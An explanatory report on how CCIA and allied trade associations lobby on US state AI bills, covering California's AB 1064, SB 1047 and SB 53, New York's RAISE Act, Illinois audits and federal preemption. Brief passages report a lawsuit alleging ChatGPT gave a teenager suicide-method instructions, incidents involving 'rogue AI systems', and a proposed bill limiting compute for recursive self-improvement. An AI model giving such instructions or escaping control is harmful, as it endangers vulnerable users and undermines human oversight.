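# How the Computer & Communications Industry Association works with other trade groups on AI laws

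## The associations and how a joint letter works

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association of technology companies. It has lobbied for more than fifty years, and its members employ more than 1.6 million people. Much of its AI work happens in US state capitals because states acted before Congress. Legislators in virtually every state introduced an AI bill in 2025, according to CCIA's *State Legislation*, while Congress was still considering what to do. CCIA works with other associations on many of these bills. It signs their letters or asks them to sign its own, and it joins some of them in court.

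### Who the associations are

TechNet is probably CCIA's closest counterpart. It calls itself a national, bipartisan network of technology executives, and in June 2026 it counted more than 100 member companies with five million employees (TechNet, 2026). NetChoice also represents online businesses, and describes its purpose as promoting free enterprise and free expression on the internet (NetChoice, 2026). Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, places itself on the centre-left.

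Other associations represent particular parts of the industry. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) says it represents the "enterprise software sector" (BSA, 2026), meaning companies that sell software to other organisations. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents software and information businesses, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents large technology companies across hardware, software and services. The US Chamber of Commerce and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) represent businesses across the economy, including technology companies. In Brussels, DOT Europe represents internet companies, and DIGITALEUROPE represents the wider digital industry, with national trade associations among its members.

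Several of these groups share their biggest members. TechNet's members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). NetChoice's include Google and Meta, according to MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors*. Google and Meta have also long belonged to CCIA, so a letter to a legislator from all three associations may represent Meta three times.

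### Letters, parallel filings and lawsuits

In a joint letter, several organisations sign one text to lawmakers. The lead organisation usually drafts it and collects the signatures. In parallel filings, each association sends its own letter or testimony, taking the same side on the same bill. Parallel filings take more work, but no association has to compromise on wording.

The associations face the same choice in court. NetChoice and CCIA have sued together, most prominently against the Florida and Texas social media laws that reached the Supreme Court as *Moody v. NetChoice*. In AI copyright cases they have instead filed amicus briefs, in which an outsider to a lawsuit advises the court, with partners that vary by case. CCIA (2025) joined a Chamber of Progress brief in *Doe v. GitHub*. In the *Mosaic LLM* litigation, CCIA (2026) filed with NetChoice and a group called A.I. Progress to argue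 that training AI models on copyrighted works is fair use. Chamber of Progress supported the same defendants in a separate brief with a digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026).

Legislatures track associations' formal positions on bills. An association that opposes a bill wants it to fail, while one that takes an "oppose unless amended" position would drop its opposition if legislators made the changes it specified. Once a bill has passed, or is about to, opponents can ask the governor to veto it. CCIA sometimes does this alone. In July 2026, it asked New York's governor to veto a bill on chatbot features for minors (CCIA, 2026).

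These letters also often mention frontier models and preemption. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and several laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

A signature is evidence that an association agreed with one text on one date. It doesn't show how strongly the association cares or whether every member company agrees. A missing signature is even weaker evidence, because the association may have had other priorities or preferred its own arguments. In 2026, for example, CalChamber and TechNet both wanted changes to a California chatbot bill. CalChamber led a coalition against it, and TechNet wrote separately to raise the bill's overlap with existing law, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted.

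### A letter in detail: AB 1064

In 2025 California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. It mainly targeted companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a partner or a therapist. By August the bill was before the Senate Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills cost the state. On 18 August CCIA (2025) sent the committee a letter opposing the bill. The other signers were TechNet, CalChamber, CalBroadband, which represents broadband companies, and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit civil lawsuits. The letter shows signs of reuse, as it opens by addressing the Appropriations Committee but closes with an appeal to "Senate Judiciary members".

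The signers started with the definition. The bill then defined a companion chatbot as a system that gave adaptive, human-like responses and would foreseeably meet a user's social needs, exhibit anthropomorphic features and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The signers applied this definition to a technical support bot. It has a name and a friendly manner, so it is anthropomorphic, and it remembers the customer's last fault report, so it sustains a relationship. The bill left social needs undefined, so they borrowed a theory that lists affection, behavioural confirmation and status. They argued that politeness might count as affection, and that telling a customer he followed the right steps might count as confirmation. The argument about confirmation is a stretch, but the missing definition was a real gap. The signers also asked for an exemption for bots that only do customer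 service or a particular task.

The signers next objected to the bill's ban on knowingly or recklessly using a child's personal information to train or fine-tune a covered product. They wrote that a security tool that learns from network traffic would almost certainly learn from some children's traffic. A parent who asks for a birthday poem and types in a son's age and birth date has also supplied a child's personal information. To comply, developers would have to check ages or search through prompts. The signers conceded that many systems do not fine-tune on what users type, so the poem example applies less widely than it first seems to.

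They argued that the bill's vague definitions and broad ban would together violate minors' First Amendment right to receive information. They relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. They focused most on 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the bill treated like small children. The precedent helps their argument, but it concerned finished games that people had written, and the signers cited no case about text that a machine composes in reply to a child.

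In a short section on private lawsuits, the signers argued that letting individuals sue would reward lawyers for stretching already vague language, and that fear of litigation would discourage innovation.

### The fiscal figures

The weakest part of the letter is its closing estimates of lost tax revenue. In the smaller scenario, AI companies move 2,000 jobs out of California. At $200,000 each, those jobs pay $400 million a year, which the letter correctly calculates would yield $29 million in income tax at an effective rate of 7.25%. The signers then add "up to" $15 million in tax on employees' stock gains and call the $44 million total a floor, but a sum that includes an upper bound can't be a floor. They justify the word by pointing to other taxes California might lose with the jobs, but they don't estimate those. At the same 7.25% rate, $15 million would also require about $103,000 in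 taxable stock gains per worker every year.

A larger scenario, with 20,000 jobs and "at least" $440 million, is the smaller one multiplied by ten. The signers don't explain why the jobs would move in either scenario. The bill applied to products for children in California, so a company serving those children from Texas would face the same rules.

The headline range for lost tax revenue is $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year by the end of the decade. The signers took forecasts that AI will raise output by 1% to 15%, applied those percentages to California's tax revenue of about $266 billion, and counted the whole result as the potential loss. That assumes California forgoes AI's entire boost to output. The signers did call this a worst case, in which the state had effectively banned most practical uses of AI or confined them to a tiny share of users. A bill about children's products would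 restrict AI far less. The $44 million in the smaller scenario is under 0.02% of the state's tax revenue.

The Senate committee instead estimated the cost to government. It put the Department of Justice's costs at about $500,000 or less and called the cost to the courts unknown but potentially significant, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff updated after the veto.

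### From amendment to veto

The Senate then narrowed the bill by removing several provisions and exempting internal business tools and bots used solely for customer service. Legislative staff wrote that the changes dealt with matters that had "raised opposition concerns", while the bill's supporters attributed them to the state's budget problems. The signers got the change they had asked for in August.

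The same five groups stayed opposed and sent Governor Gavin Newsom a veto request on 19 September, again led by CCIA (2025). They thanked legislators for the customer service exemption and dropped the complaint about training data. Under the new definition, a system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship and, among other things, ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions. The signers replied that a bot checking whether a user needs anything is asking about desires, which can be emotions. They repeated the earlier fiscal figures, although the bill now covered far fewer products.

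By then the dispute focused more clearly on a provision in the final bill that barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harms. The California Legislature's summary lists encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, sexual exchanges, and putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Legislative staff quoted the CCIA-led coalition's argument that no general-purpose model could meet this test. Ordinary advice on healthy eating might encourage disordered eating in a child with an undisclosed eating disorder, and a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus should perhaps not get the accurate answer. This argument is better than the one about technical support bots because it concerns what any generative model might do, however carefully legislators define the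 product.

Supporters regarded the inclusion of general-purpose chatbots as deliberate. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. It pointed to two deaths by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had formed a relationship with a companion character. Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and his family's lawsuit alleges that it gave him instructions on suicide methods. A law limited to products sold as companions would not have applied to the second case. According to the legislative analysis, the bill's definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship.

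Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools, which was the coalition's central claim. His message did not mention tax revenue, private lawsuits or the First Amendment. The letters' effect is impossible to isolate because the associations also used other means. TechNet ran an advertising campaign against the bill in September, and Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

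### SB 243 and the law of 2026

Newsom instead signed SB 243, a narrower bill that requires operators of companion chatbots to keep protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit output.

CCIA changed its position on SB 243. In July 2025, CCIA (2025) testified that the bill "casts too wide a net" and objected to its audits, repeated notices and private lawsuits. In September, with AB 1064 also close to the governor's desk, CCIA (2025) commended SB 243 for setting safety standards without an overbroad ban. Late amendments had also changed the bill by adding exemptions for video games and smart speakers, Lima-Strong reported, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support. CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to embrace SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, while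 TechNet continued to oppose both bills. CCIA and TechNet had signed the same letters against AB 1064, but their disagreement over SB 243 did not appear in those letters.

On 10 September 2026, about a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which amends SB 243. Operators must now assess risks to child users and submit to independent child safety audits, and the law adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. CCIA had objected to both audits and private lawsuits in 2025.

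### Parallel filings in Connecticut

In 2026, the associations wrote separately about Connecticut's SB 5, which raised many of the same issues. The bill covered companion chatbots, automated employment decisions, training programmes and protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Like AB 1064, the bill as introduced barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that might foreseeably put validating the user ahead of factual accuracy.

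NetChoice filed on 3 March and objected on constitutional grounds. It argued that a state that punishes a chatbot for inaccuracy has to decide what is true in conversations about religion or personal values. It also reminded legislators that it had already won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, which amounts to a threat to sue. As an alternative, it proposed passing only the training programmes.

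CCIA (2026) wrote a day later and focused on practical problems. It argued that hourly reminders would cause "notice fatigue", as cookie banners have, and that a duty to detect signs of distress might push companies to monitor conversations constantly. Both associations objected to vague terms, age checks, duplication of existing law and a patchwork of state rules.

CCIA's and NetChoice's arguments weren't entirely consistent. CCIA complained that terms such as "frontier developer" were loose enough to cover customer service chat and workplace software. NetChoice had told the same committee that the bill's frontier rules used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which almost no company's software would reach. A lead drafting one letter for both groups would probably have caught the inconsistency.

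Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 5. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarises its testimony alongside the other two. The committee revised the text and approved it on 16 March. In late April the Consumer Technology Association took a softer position, asking House leaders to narrow the bill and align it with emerging national standards (CTA, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 27 May, according to Mondaq.

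These two cases don't show that joint letters succeed and parallel filings fail, because the governors faced different choices. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he had SB 243 available as a substitute. Connecticut's governor had a single package, and even its opponents liked parts of it.

### Who takes the lead

Different associations lead the coalition letters in CCIA's online library, *Briefs and Written Submissions*. Its 2026 entries include letters on California bills led by CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA. Outside California, CCIA commented under its own name on AI bills in Ohio, Nebraska and Hawaii, but in October 2026 it posted a coalition letter led by SIIA for a New York City Council hearing on AI.

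The group that leads a joint letter affects its content. In August 2025, CalChamber led a letter against AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care (CalChamber, 2025). CCIA, TechNet and SIIA signed it, but most of the 23 signers came from outside the technology industry, including insurers, staffing agencies and the College Board. Accordingly, the letter describes how a staffing agency would have to notify thousands of people who never applied for a job, and it asks legislators to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer. The signers also asked legislators to delete the third-party audits, allow at least 60 days to correct violations, and add a clause stopping cities and counties from writing their own rules.

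CCIA's own letter of April 2026 was about SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, which would require large platforms to act on reports of unauthorised digital replicas of real people. TechNet, CalChamber, the Civil Justice Association and Internet Works joined CCIA in taking an "oppose unless amended" position (CCIA, 2026). They argued that platforms facing damages would remove parody and news along with the fakes, since no court would rule first on whether a replica was unlawful. They said liability should fall on the person who knowingly posts the replica. The groups proposed no replacement wording, so "unless amended" mostly meant that they were willing to negotiate.

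SIIA (2024), CalChamber, NetChoice, TechNet and CCIA had made this argument before, in September 2024, when they asked Newsom to veto AB 2655, which required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content. They said platforms could not reliably identify manipulated material and would block too much. They preferred AB 2355, a bill aimed at the people who make misleading content. AB 2655 became law, but a federal court later invalidated parts of it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The 2026 letter cites that ruling as a warning about SB 1142.

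TechNet's letter on SB 1050 is the most specific of these letters. The bill requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that look human but depict no identifiable person. On 8 June 2026 TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA sent the Assembly's privacy committee replacement text for several clauses. They wanted disclosure only where an advertisement was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material. They asked for 30 days to correct mistakes, a $25,000 cap on civil penalties and an end to private enforcement. They also complained that the phrase "computational techniques" might cover ordinary colour correction.

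One of the signers' requests backfired. The draft counted a synthetic "voice" as a performer but excluded audio-only advertisements. The signers called this inconsistent and asked legislators to strike "voice", but legislators removed the audio exclusion instead. In a follow-up that August, TechNet (2026) thanked legislators for limiting the liability of companies that merely distribute advertisements, asked them to restore the audio exemption, and repeated the requests on deception, lawsuits and time to correct. The Senate gave final approval on 31 August by 40 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). The final version covers only figures made at least partly with generative AI, which resolves the concern about colour correction, but it still applies to radio and podcast advertisements, as Tobey and colleagues point out.

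## State bills on frontier models in California and New York

In 2024 California Senator Scott Wiener tried to regulate the most powerful AI models with SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of a later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk.

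Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

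### Four requests for a veto

CCIA, TechNet and SIIA at first opposed SB 1047 together. In May 2024, they and seven other business groups signed a CalChamber letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, available as SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By late summer the opponents had split into several groups, and Governor Newsom received four separate letters in about two weeks.

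The US Chamber of Commerce wrote alone on 22 August. Eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom, sent a joint letter a few days later. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote together on 30 August. CalChamber's letter of 6 September had 14 signers, including CCIA, TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and several local business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group was the only organisation to sign both CalChamber's letter and the one from the eight organisations.

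Developer liability was the most common complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) describes a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. It compares the developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous car around the engine. The comparison overstates the bill, which required "reasonable care" rather than a guarantee. The signers knew this, and they raised a better objection when they asked whether releasing a model could ever count as reasonable if some risk of misuse remained. SIIA and CTA made a similar point more directly in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), arguing that no standards existed for measuring the risk of misuse, so a developer could not know when it had done enough.

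Only CalChamber's coalition criticized the customer checks. It argued that cloud companies would have to collect personal data and guess at customers' intentions, and that customers might move to foreign providers. In May the signers had also pointed out that the bill didn't explain who "operates" a cluster. It could be the owner of the machines, the owner of the software or the customer renting time on the machines. They objected to the shutdown duty partly because developers don't control the computers that run their open-source models.

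The two coalitions also criticised the bill's measures of size differently. CalChamber's signers argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, since a small, cheap model might be more dangerous than a large one. In the letter posted by NetChoice (2024), the eight signers focused on the cost test, which was tied to average market prices for cloud computing. They argued that this average would be almost impossible to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices.

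They differed most over whether there was a problem to solve. The eight signers called the harms "entirely theoretical", noted that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently. The absence of past disasters was weak evidence about the future models the bill was meant to cover. CalChamber's coalition also doubted that the threats were imminent, but it called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". It offered to support a California executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps one built on the new standards from the federal US AI Safety Institute.

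The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised more general objections. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), it called the bill premature and warned that it would deter small businesses from using open-source models.

According to the CalChamber coalition, Wiener repeatedly cited Congress's inaction on social media and data privacy as a reason for California to go first, and supporters maintained that the bill would affect only the largest companies. The signers answered that federal agencies were already working on AI safety, and that startups build on large models and would suffer if developers stopped sharing them. The $100 million threshold supports the claim that only the largest companies would have had direct duties. The indirect effect on startups is harder to judge because it depends on how many developers would have withheld their models.

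### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

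The first of these reasons is nearly the same as the CalChamber coalition's argument about computing power. But Newsom rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. CCIA (2024) commended the veto and said it had opposed the bill for treating developers as responsible for unforeseen uses, whereas Newsom's reasons concerned the bill's scope.

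### SB 53 as a test of the offer

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, with no shutdown duty, customer checks or ban on releasing risky models. The September version required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They also had to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. All frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if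 lives were in imminent danger. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported catastrophic risks.

SB 53 was close to what CalChamber's coalition had offered to support. The coalition's signers had said many of their members backed President Biden's executive order on AI, which required some developers to notify the government about training and share their safety test results. The bill required similar information, along with a description of how developers used national and international standards. It also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. The match was imperfect because President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and federal standards were less settled than they had been.

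CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, demanded a veto of SB 1047 but took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, BSA and CTA opposed SB 53 outright. Anthropic supported it, writing that the bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what leading developers already did.

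The committee warned on 11 September that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, but the joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet discusses the text of 5 September in detail. The three groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and listed the changes they still wanted. Their first objection was that the bill exempted smaller companies from its main duties, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a powerful model. The governor's experts had made the same criticism of thresholds based on company size. Still, the objection was odd from a coalition that had warned a year earlier about burdens on startups, because acting on it would have meant regulating some of them.

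The Business Software Alliance (BSA) objected to an earlier version of the bill in its letter *Senate Bill 53* (21 August 2025), so its opposition is more likely to have been out of date. BSA wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI rather than for foundation models, since a foundation model might support critical infrastructure or help someone write a recipe. That approach suits business software, where a company chooses the use and can manage its risks. It works less well against a person who misuses a general chatbot to plan an attack, because no business has deployed the model for that purpose. BSA also called third-party audits premature because auditors had no agreed standards and would need access to trade secrets.

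### Which cuts the associations had asked for

Committee staff listed more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The associations had asked for some of these changes, but not all of them.

| Change by September 2025 | What the associations had requested |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 dropped | BSA had called them premature |
| Revenue threshold for large developers raised from $100 million to $500 million | CalChamber's coalition wanted no threshold based on company size |
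| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | The coalition wanted 60 days to correct violations, and did not get them |
| Attorney General's power to redefine covered developers removed | The coalition had objected to this power |
| "Dangerous capabilities" merged into "catastrophic risk" | The coalition had called the overlapping terms confusing |
| Contractors removed from whistleblower protections | The coalition had objected to classing contractors as employees |

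The date of the coalition's first letter on the July text, 12 July, partly explains this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length in an analysis for a 16 July hearing. When the coalition wrote it, the bill had no audit requirement, revenue threshold or stated penalty. Wiener agreed at the hearing to add all three, and legislators had removed or softened them by September. The coalition could not have requested these changes, the three most prominent cuts, in its July letter because the provisions were not yet in the bill.

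The penalty change both helped and hurt companies. The July amendments had capped the fine for an unknowing, harmless violation at $10,000 and allowed 30 days to correct a first one. The September text replaced the tiered fines with a single maximum of $1 million, adjusted for severity. This lowered the maximum for the worst offenders, but a company that filed a report late was no longer guaranteed the $10,000 cap or 30 days to correct a first mistake. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet complained that a "possible paperwork error" might now cost $1 million.

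The less prominent changes follow the July letter more closely. The signers had asked that developers be allowed to use existing model cards, the documents they publish with new models, instead of a separate transparency report, and legislators agreed. The signers had also wanted the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude publicly available information, and legislators added that exemption. Legislators went further than the signers had proposed on contractors. The signers had suggested a new term that would cover both employees and contractors, but legislators left contractors out entirely, so an outside safety tester now has no protection under the whistleblower provisions.

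Chamber of Progress sent a separate letter in July, parts of which seem to concern an earlier version of the bill. The group objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July version defined large developers only by the number of computing operations used in training.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. CCIA had hardened its position by then. It and Chamber of Progress called for a veto, according to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law*. Some of the associations' member companies were more favourable. Meta, a CCIA member, called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI, which BSA listed as a member, said it was pleased with the law's path toward harmonisation with federal rules. Chamber of Progress had said in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. Two weeks after the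 signing, CCIA (2025) was still concerned about the combined effect of SB 53 and another AI measure, AB 853, on innovation.

### The RAISE Act in New York

CCIA joined a broader alliance in New York than it had in California in 2024. On 12 May 2025, eight organisations and one individual wrote to legislative leaders opposing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill requiring the largest developers to adopt safety plans and report incidents. The organisations were CCIA, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, SIIA, R Street, TechFreedom and Engine, a startup group. TechNet did not sign. CCIA lists the text in its library as a Chamber of Progress coalition letter, which suggests that Chamber of Progress led it.

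The R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) objected mainly to duties that apply before a model's release. It argued that developers improve models through rapid testing and revision, so reviews and annual audits would delay each new version. It also warned that compliance would be hardest for new companies, citing New York's more than 2,000 AI startups. The concern about delay is reasonable, but few of those startups could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. The letter also said the bill could "potentially" require official approval before release.

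The signers also pointed to the bill's exemption for Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. They asked why legislators would exempt any model if models were inherently dangerous, and concluded that legislators had implicitly admitted the regulation was unnecessary. This doesn't follow, since the state may have trusted a project it oversees. At most, the argument supports removing the exemption.

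The associations then wrote separately. On 3 June CCIA (2025) told Assembly leaders that it stood by the joint letter, repeated that letter's point about liability for third parties' actions, and added that the bill would void contract terms that shift liability to users. CCIA explained that open-source licences have long contained such terms because volunteers and companies who give software away cannot control what others do with it. This argument is more precise than any in the joint letter, and it concerns a clause that legislators could have removed without abandoning the bill.

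New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supported the bill. Five days later, CCIA and NetChoice each asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. NetChoice added a First Amendment claim in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), arguing that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would compel them to speak. It relied on its 2024 win against a California law in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings don't bind courts in New York.

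Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for a repeat. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. By July 2026, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) described the California and New York laws as very similar in scope and substance. The associations failed to stop the act, but the amended version was much closer to a disclosure law than the bill they had opposed in May.

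### Audits and "speed limits" in 2026

Illinois brought back audits with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

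Sources disagree on whether Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. DLA Piper says it was, but Capitol News Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law. By either account, Illinois was the first to require annual audits.

TechNet objected to the audits during the Illinois debate. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, CCIA argued that no credible system of independent auditors yet existed. BSA had made the same argument against SB 53 a year earlier. The Illinois House nonetheless passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

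California then began to build such a system. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but BSA opposed them. BSA had said in 2025 that audits needed professional standards first, and it now objected to California setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. The two positions are consistent, though they leave companies waiting for standards with no fixed date.

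Newsom went further the same month. He ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans after alarm over incidents involving rogue AI systems, and the order revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalChamber's coalition had offered in 2024 to support two forms of state action, one of which was an executive order.

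On 7 December 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which proposes AI "speed limits". The bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A legislative package introduced that day also includes emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

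No joint letter on the bill had appeared when its sponsors introduced it. CCIA, TechNet and BSA have reason to reuse their earlier objections because the bill relies on computing power and outside verification. But the argument that small models may be just as dangerous is weaker here, because the bill targets laboratories that use very large amounts of computing power to speed up their own research.

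## Federal preemption of state AI laws

The technology associations would rather settle these disputes in Congress than bill by bill in the states. On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, TechNet (2024) asked congressional leaders for "full federal preemption" of state AI laws. TechNet was tracking 473 state AI bills, up from 69 the year before, and argued that small companies would struggle most with conflicting rules because they have fewer lawyers.

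### Three ways to override a state law

Preemption can take several forms with very different effects. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 24 hours.

A moratorium would bar the state from enforcing that rule for a fixed period. Congress would not have to replace the rule, so developers might have no duty to report at all.

If Congress replaced state laws with a national standard that set a 72-hour deadline, developers would have 72 hours everywhere, including in a state that would otherwise require 24.

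Floor preemption would make the 72-hour deadline a minimum standard. The 24-hour rule would remain in force because it is stricter, but the 72-hour deadline would replace a neighbouring state's 15-day rule. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which the associations want to end.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The House version exempted criminal laws, but Senator Ted Cruz's version did not, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank that criticised both. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants. His revision mentioned $500 million in new money, but the think tank argued that states that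 kept their AI laws probably risked losing funding from the whole $42.5 billion programme.

CCIA supported preemption in May with an estimate that it would benefit the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. CCIA raised its estimate to $600 billion, and the Chamber of Commerce also backed a moratorium, as S&P Global (2025) reported, but Congress did not adopt one. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions because a president cannot repeal state laws by order. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some of the broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade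 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In comments on a related Federal Trade Commission policy statement, NetChoice endorsed the order's aim of curbing a 50-state patchwork of AI laws. It also asked the FTC to protect companies that comply with state law in good faith. The request makes sense, since a company shouldn't face a federal penalty for obeying its state, but it also shows how little the order had changed, because the state laws were still in force.

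### The January 2026 letter

On 28 January 2026, 43 organisations wrote to Congress asking for "targeted" and temporary preemption. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, led the letter. The signatories included CCIA, NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Insights Association, which had joined CCIA in the SB 53 dispute. Most of the others were conservative or free-market groups such as Americans for Tax Reform, the Goldwater Institute and R Street. TechNet, Chamber of Progress, BSA, ITI and the US Chamber did not sign.

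Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argued that a few large states were setting national policy by default. Its signers said a pause on state laws would give Congress time to write a lasting framework, while existing laws and federal agencies continued to protect the public. They did not say how long the pause should last, which state laws it should cover or what the framework should require.

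The groups that didn't sign the letter don't necessarily oppose preemption. TechNet had asked for a stronger version in 2024, and the US Chamber had supported a moratorium weeks before the letter. The letter's praise for Trump's "foresight" may have put off the centre-left Chamber of Progress, but that group has not said why it didn't sign.

### From the White House framework to the June draft

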